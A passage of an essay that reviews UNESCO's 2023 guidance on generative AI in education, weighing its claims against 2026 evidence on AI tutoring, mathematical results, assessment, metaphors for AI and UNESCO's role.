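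It is less clear who checks that products meet the standards. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published its own table of how it meets each one. It also says its chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department on developing the standards. The table may still be accurate, and people who build these products know things that officials don't, but a school that relies on it is taking the seller's word, much as it would have in 2023.

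### Proof that a tool teaches

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (November 2026), is the best guide to whether a provider could prove that its tool teaches if a government required it. At the end of June, the review's collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 of them, about 3%, met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect.

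Researchers had attempted more studies than the 52 in the review. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were randomised trials or comparable designs. An AI model did the first screening, researchers then examined 97 papers, and 32 passed. The collection draws mainly on a single preprint server, so the review may also have missed good studies in education journals. A head teacher would still find little evidence about 15-year-olds, because most of the research on student tools took place in universities and only five of the new studies tested them in American schools.

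Pupils generally did better when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one of the more encouraging studies, American high school students with an interactive AI tool outperformed others with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Another study in American schools found no significant improvement on a delayed test. Researchers who found lasting gains had tested for them after three days to a week, and nobody has yet shown that the gains persist over the long term.

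Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoy learning with AI even when they learn no more from it. A school that tried the tutor for a month and then asked pupils whether it had helped could easily get positive but misleading answers. Teachers' tools also need checking, because in one experiment, giving teachers a general AI support tool lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers.

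The evidence for England's hints-first rule is weaker than the rule's detail suggests. In March 2026, the previous edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* found tools with such teaching guardrails more promising than general-purpose chatbots. By November the evidence was more mixed, because purpose-built tools did not always outperform general chatbots and studies of when to offer help had conflicting results. The rule is still a sensible precaution, given the evidence that pupils learn less when AI does the work, but an AI tutor's compliance with it is not evidence that pupils learn from that tutor.

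A strict reading of the demand for proof of effectiveness before adoption would therefore keep nearly every current product out of schools. Some parents in New York and Los Angeles might welcome that. It would also make the proof very hard to obtain, since researchers can't measure what a tool does until pupils use it. It would be more workable to let a limited number of schools adopt a tool for a fixed period if they take part in a shared trial. Five schools the size of the hypothetical school would have 900 pupils in total, enough to detect the smaller effect if each school randomly chose which of its own pupils used the tool. A ministry could organise this trial far more easily than a head teacher could, and it could require the provider to keep the same model running until the final test.

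## What the guidance says AI can do, and what its critics say

According to Miao and Holmes, a chatbot learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which others, then answers by repeating the common patterns without understanding the words or the world they refer to. They conclude that generative AI can produce new content but "cannot generate new ideas" or solutions to real-world problems, and that nobody should rely on it to be accurate.

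They also mention the nickname "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave to language models in 2021. The nickname expressed both a warning about harm and a low opinion of the models' abilities. *Metaphors of AI in Education*, the editorial of a journal collection (Ferreira, Costello et al., 2025), says the parrot illustrates how a believable voice can charm listeners while hiding problems such as discrimination.

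### New ideas since 2023

The claim about new ideas has proved wrong, most clearly in mathematics. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

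On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem concerns linear rules that move the points of a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space without stretching any of them beyond a fixed factor. The question is whether every such rule must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, leaving aside trivial cases. Claude proved the answer is no by constructing a rule that keeps no such part.

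Claude could not have copied that counterexample from its training data, because nobody had found one. Perhaps it only recombined known techniques, but most mathematicians do the same, and if recombination can settle a question like this one, being limited to it doesn't show teachers much about what AI can't do. A better defence of Miao and Holmes is that their argument was mainly about the real world, which a language model does not observe, and a proof requires no observation. A model that can settle a problem about infinite-dimensional spaces may still be unable to explain why a particular class in Nairobi has stopped doing its homework. But they wrote "new ideas" without that restriction, so the sentence will mislead teachers who read it today.

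The proofs don't settle whether AI understands anything, because people define understanding differently. If it means being able to apply concepts correctly to unfamiliar problems, the best models have a good deal of it in mathematics. If it requires conscious experience, a proof is poor evidence either way. Under both definitions, though, Miao and Holmes were wrong to infer in the guidance that AI cannot have new ideas because it does not understand. Either the models understand something or new ideas do not require understanding.

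Their description of the mechanism is also out of date. AI companies still begin by training a model to predict text, but they then have it attempt large numbers of problems and reward the attempts that succeed. A model trained this way can learn methods that were not common patterns in human writing.

### The warnings that still hold

Much of the guidance's caution does not depend on the claim about new ideas. Miao and Holmes warn that users mostly miss a chatbot's errors unless they already know the subject. Anthropic's researchers confirmed Claude's proof, and a formal version of it passed computer proof checkers. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War has no comparable check on the answer. She will probably see fewer errors than she would have in 2023, but that also gives her less reason to look for them.

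The warning about dominant viewpoints also still holds. A model is likely to repeat beliefs that appear often in its training data, and communities that publish little online have little effect on its answers. A model can be original in mathematics and still give every pupil in a country the same mainstream account of a colonial war. Developers can train it to present more views, but then a company chooses which ones.

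Better AI makes one of the warnings more serious. Miao and Holmes point out that writing helps people structure their thinking, and that someone who starts from a chatbot's outline skips much of that work. They borrow the phrase "writing without thinking" for this, and Giannini had the same worry. In 2023 a pupil often had to repair a chatbot's essay before handing it in, which at least required reading it, but chatbots' essays now need much less repair. The Stanford review found that pupils generally learn less when AI produces the work for them, which fits this concern but does not establish what happens to their thinking over several years.

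### Two mistakes that were visible in 2023

Miao and Holmes could not have known about the proofs of 2026, but they could have avoided two other mistakes. First, they present generative adversarial networks, or GANs, as the usual method for producing images. In a GAN, one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first improves by learning to fool the second. By 2023 most leading image generators instead used diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. These generators included DALL·E 2, which is on the guidance's own list of image tools.

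The other mistake is the parameter count given for GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people often use the count as a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI had not published a count for GPT-4, but Miao and Holmes print a reported one in a table and then call it debunked in an endnote. It is hard to see why they kept it, since readers who copy the table into a slide will rarely check the endnotes.

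Neither mistake affects the advice on regulation, since a minister can pass a data protection law without knowing how DALL·E 2 works. But people have also used the guidance as a teaching text. A reviewer for MERLOT, an online catalogue of teaching materials, called it "authoritative, accurate, relevant and concise" and recommended it for uses including teacher training. Trainee teachers who learned about image generation from it would have learned a method that was already going out of use.

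### Uses that are "potential but unproven"

Miao and Holmes have a low opinion of the technology, but they propose several uses for it, which they label "potential but unproven". Researchers might use a chatbot to help outline a project or review literature. Teachers might use it to plan a course or answer routine questions. Learners might use it as a one-to-one coach for languages, art or coding, or as an adviser on projects, and it might support pupils with disabilities. The label was accurate in 2023 and is still accurate for most of these uses.

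The planning method may last longer than the list of uses. Miao and Holmes work through each use under six headings, which amount to these questions:

1. Which subjects or problems does the use suit?
2. What should come of it?
3. Which tool is appropriate, and what advantage does it have?
4. What must the users already know or be able to do?
5. What teaching methods and prompts must people supply?
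6. What could go wrong?

The fourth and fifth questions are the most valuable, because sellers of educational software have little reason to raise them. They would rather advertise that their products work for every pupil and save teachers time.

One proposed use is the "Socratic challenger", a chatbot meant to question a student's beliefs until she understands the subject better or discovers something new. If a 16-year-old student thinks voting should be compulsory, the chatbot might ask whether a citizen who objects to every candidate should have to vote, and then whether the student's answer also applies to jury service.

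The student must be old enough to talk to a chatbot alone and know enough to judge its answers. If it wrongly states that Australia has abolished compulsory voting, she must be able to catch the mistake or at least suspect one. Her teacher should prepare questions of increasing depth that she can adapt. She can also start by asking the chatbot for questions that test her thinking, then make her request more specific. The risk is that the chatbot leads every student through the same standard views, leaving a class of 30 with a narrower range of opinions than it started with.

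This plan is sensible for a good student with a good teacher. It is much less useful for a student who knows little about voting, and she may need the practice more. Teachers would also have to watch for chatbots that give in as soon as a student pushes back. Miao and Holmes describe the result they hope for but not how to measure it. A teacher could ask students to argue the opposite side a week later, without AI, and compare them with a class whose students had debated each other instead.

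### Models made for education

Miao and Holmes have somewhat higher hopes for what they call "EdGPT", a general model that a developer trains further on a smaller amount of good educational material, such as lesson plans and texts at the right level for a particular age. Their two examples, both Chinese, are EduChat, from East China Normal University, and MathGPT, from TAL Education Group. In theory such a model could follow a curriculum more closely and produce less biased or unsuitable content. They warn that it would still make errors, because it inherits the general model's weaknesses.

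Miao and Holmes also recognize that teaching takes more than subject knowledge. A model can answer every school algebra question correctly and still teach algebra badly, so developers would have to build in knowledge of how people learn. To find out what helps, developers would probably want records of real pupils' conversations, and Miao and Holmes leave open how much of that data anyone could ethically collect.

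The mixed results for purpose-built tools in the Stanford review support the caution about EdGPT. General models have also improved so quickly that an educational version built on last year's model may draw on less knowledge than this year's ordinary chatbot. Specialised tools can still be useful, since a school may care more about a tool's limits and privacy than about its knowledge, but the label "made for education" is weak evidence that a tool teaches better.

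### Assessment

In 2023, many teachers mainly wanted to know how to catch pupils who handed in essays written by a chatbot. Miao and Holmes advised teachers to redesign written assignments, because there was too little evidence that detection tools worked. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector that July because of its low accuracy.

Even a fairly good detector would miss some cheating and accuse some innocent pupils. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils hand in 200 essays and a chatbot wrote 20 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flags only 2% of the others would catch 16 pupils who cheated, miss four, and accuse about four who did not cheat. About one accusation in five would be false, and the teacher would have no good way of telling which.

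Redesigning assignments avoids this but takes time. A teacher might have pupils write in class, or talk to each of them about what they have written. In the invented school with the mathematics tutor, talking to each of the 180 pupils for ten minutes would take 30 hours. A school could do that once or twice a year, but not for weekly homework.

Miao and Holmes also want schools to reconsider what they assess. They argue that if a chatbot can pass a test of knowledge, educators have to rethink what pupils should learn and why. They still want pupils to acquire basic knowledge and skills, alongside values, higher-order thinking and the ability to work with AI. This is reasonable, but it gives an examination board little guidance. AI's ability to pass a history test is not a reason to stop setting one, because a pupil needs to know some history to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

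### The guidance's human metaphors

Heinsfeld and Veletsianos (2025), in *The Language on GenAI*, object to the way the guidance describes AI. They carried out a critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording leads readers to take some things for granted. They looked for metaphors that personify AI and sorted them by whether they give it biological traits, cognitive abilities or leadership qualities.

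They argue that such metaphors make the technology more relatable but encourage optimism and the belief that technology determines the future of education. The guidance's language suggests a future in which AI is an essential teaching partner, and people may come to depend on it too much and supervise it too little. Their main concerns are that existing inequalities could widen if AI appears to be an independent being that can replace teachers where money is short, that language influences how institutions adopt AI, and that educators need broader and more critical ways of discussing its proper role.

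Miao and Holmes could reply that they repeatedly say AI does not understand, and it would be odd to read the guidance as naively enthusiastic about chatbots. Even so, the word "coach" undercuts these statements to some extent, because coaching requires understanding. A human coach notices when a pupil is tired, remembers last week's lesson and is accountable if things go wrong. Officials also tend to copy tables without the surrounding chapters, so a ministry could easily adopt the "one-to-one coach" without the warnings.

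The charge is weaker for the Socratic challenger, because the plan requires a knowledgeable student and a teacher who prepares the questions. A ministry that followed it could not use the chatbot to replace the teacher. The charge is stronger for the one-to-one coach, because a coach who works alone with a pupil sounds like someone who could fill a vacancy. A government that is short of mathematics teachers might buy coaching software for its poorest schools while richer schools kept their teachers. The concern about inequality is realistic, although the shortage of money would be a bigger cause than the metaphor.

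A close reading can show which metaphors a text contains, but not how they affect readers. Veletsianos has written elsewhere that the ways people speak about generative AI affect experiences, expectations and even outcomes. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving one group of school leaders a plan for an "AI coach" and another group the same plan for a "practice program", then asking both how much teacher time they would assign to it. If the answers were the same, there would be little reason to worry about the word "coach".

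Students may also personify AI without UNESCO's influence. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study in the same collection in which 124 undergraduates produced metaphors for AI that included "brain" and "human", and appeared to trust that it would help them learn.

A better metaphor is hard to find. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on educational technology, mostly agrees with the paper's suggestion to describe generative AI as a "library that retrieves and recombines information based on patterns", though he notes that "library" is a metaphor too. He also thinks the paper dwells too much on how AI differs from the things people compare it to, when the similarities matter more. Comparing a chatbot to a library could make people trust it more, because a librarian can show a reader the book that a fact came from, while a chatbot may have no source for its answer. The comparison also leaves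 out things that AI can do and libraries can't, such as proving theorems. Ferreira and colleagues object even to the word "tool", which they call "perhaps the most insidious of all metaphors" because it makes technology seem neutral.

### UNESCO's own interests

*Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance*, a 2026 article on UNESCO's role in governing AI in education, examines more than the wording of one document. In a blog post with the same title, Scapin (2026) says the article's argument concerns tensions between human rights principles, the priorities of member states, rapid digital change and the influence of large technology companies.

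Downes (2026) compares the article to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces form a perspective more than a logical argument. UNESCO presents itself as a champion of human rights and justice, and also as an organisation that anticipates disruptive technologies and sometimes helps introduce them. The article finds a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's stated commitments and its policies in practice. In Downes's reading, UNESCO should support development and human rights but may instead see AI in education as a chance to expand its role in governance.

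The 2023 guidance offers some support for both sides of this dispute. Technology companies would probably not have chosen its requirement to prove that their training data came from lawful sources. But its minimum age of 13 matched the one already in ChatGPT's terms, and UNESCO asks governments to restrain the tools while giving teachers a list of ways to use them. Doing both is not necessarily hypocritical, since health ministries regulate medicines and also advise doctors on prescribing them, though they usually wait for evidence that the medicines work.

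UNESCO's lack of regulatory powers is a more mundane explanation for some of the gap between its principles and its practice. The amount of guidance it publishes isn't good evidence of its motives, since an organisation would publish a lot whether it sincerely wanted to protect children or wanted a larger role for itself. The claim about its motives would need different evidence, such as a draft that officials softened after a company or a government complained.

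Teachers' unions have concentrated on protecting children from AI products. Education International, a federation of unions, represents more than 33 million education employees in 180 countries and territories, according to Doucet (2026), which it published. Its article *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for an AI Child Safety Pledge, which would subject developers to stricter testing and oversight. Guterres compared AI with medicines and toys, which must pass tests before they reach children. The article is about a later UN report, not the 2023 guidance, but the pledge would shift more of the work of validation to developers, since a single school can do little to validate AI products.

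### Citation and adoption

The guidance has shaped UNESCO's own programme. UNESCO published the two delayed competency frameworks in September 2024, with Miao as a co-author of both. The framework for students has 12 competencies and the one for teachers has 15. Both begin with a human-centred mindset and the ethics of AI, then cover how the technology works. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), a collection of 21 essays, names the guidance and the frameworks among its foundations. These publications do not show that the guidance has shaped schools.

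*Using Metaphors to Teach Critical AI Literacy* (Furze, 2025) describes a paper in which Furze, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins drew on UNESCO's AI competency framework to develop four possible lesson activities. Students would examine common metaphors for AI and what those metaphors leave out. The paper appeared in the same collection as Heinsfeld and Veletsianos's critique of UNESCO's work.

Other writers have summarised or classified the guidance. The ASEAN Magazine's *UNESCO Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2024) introduced the guidance's main provisions to readers in Southeast Asia. Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues (2026) place UNESCO's work in a layer of guidance for the education sector, beside binding law such as the EU's AI Act and the technical standards that suppliers can use to manage risk. This description is fair, and it explains why the guidance's influence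 is so hard to trace. A university that bans the entry of students' personal data into chatbots may have taken the idea from UNESCO, its own lawyers or another university.

A citation in a university's policy shows at most that somebody there knew of the guidance. To adopt it, the university would have to take something specific from it, such as the six planning questions, and its staff would have to use that when choosing a tool. Even a close match between a rule and the guidance can mislead, as with China's rule on primary pupils. The most convincing evidence would be a ministry's or university's record that it changed a draft rule because of the guidance.
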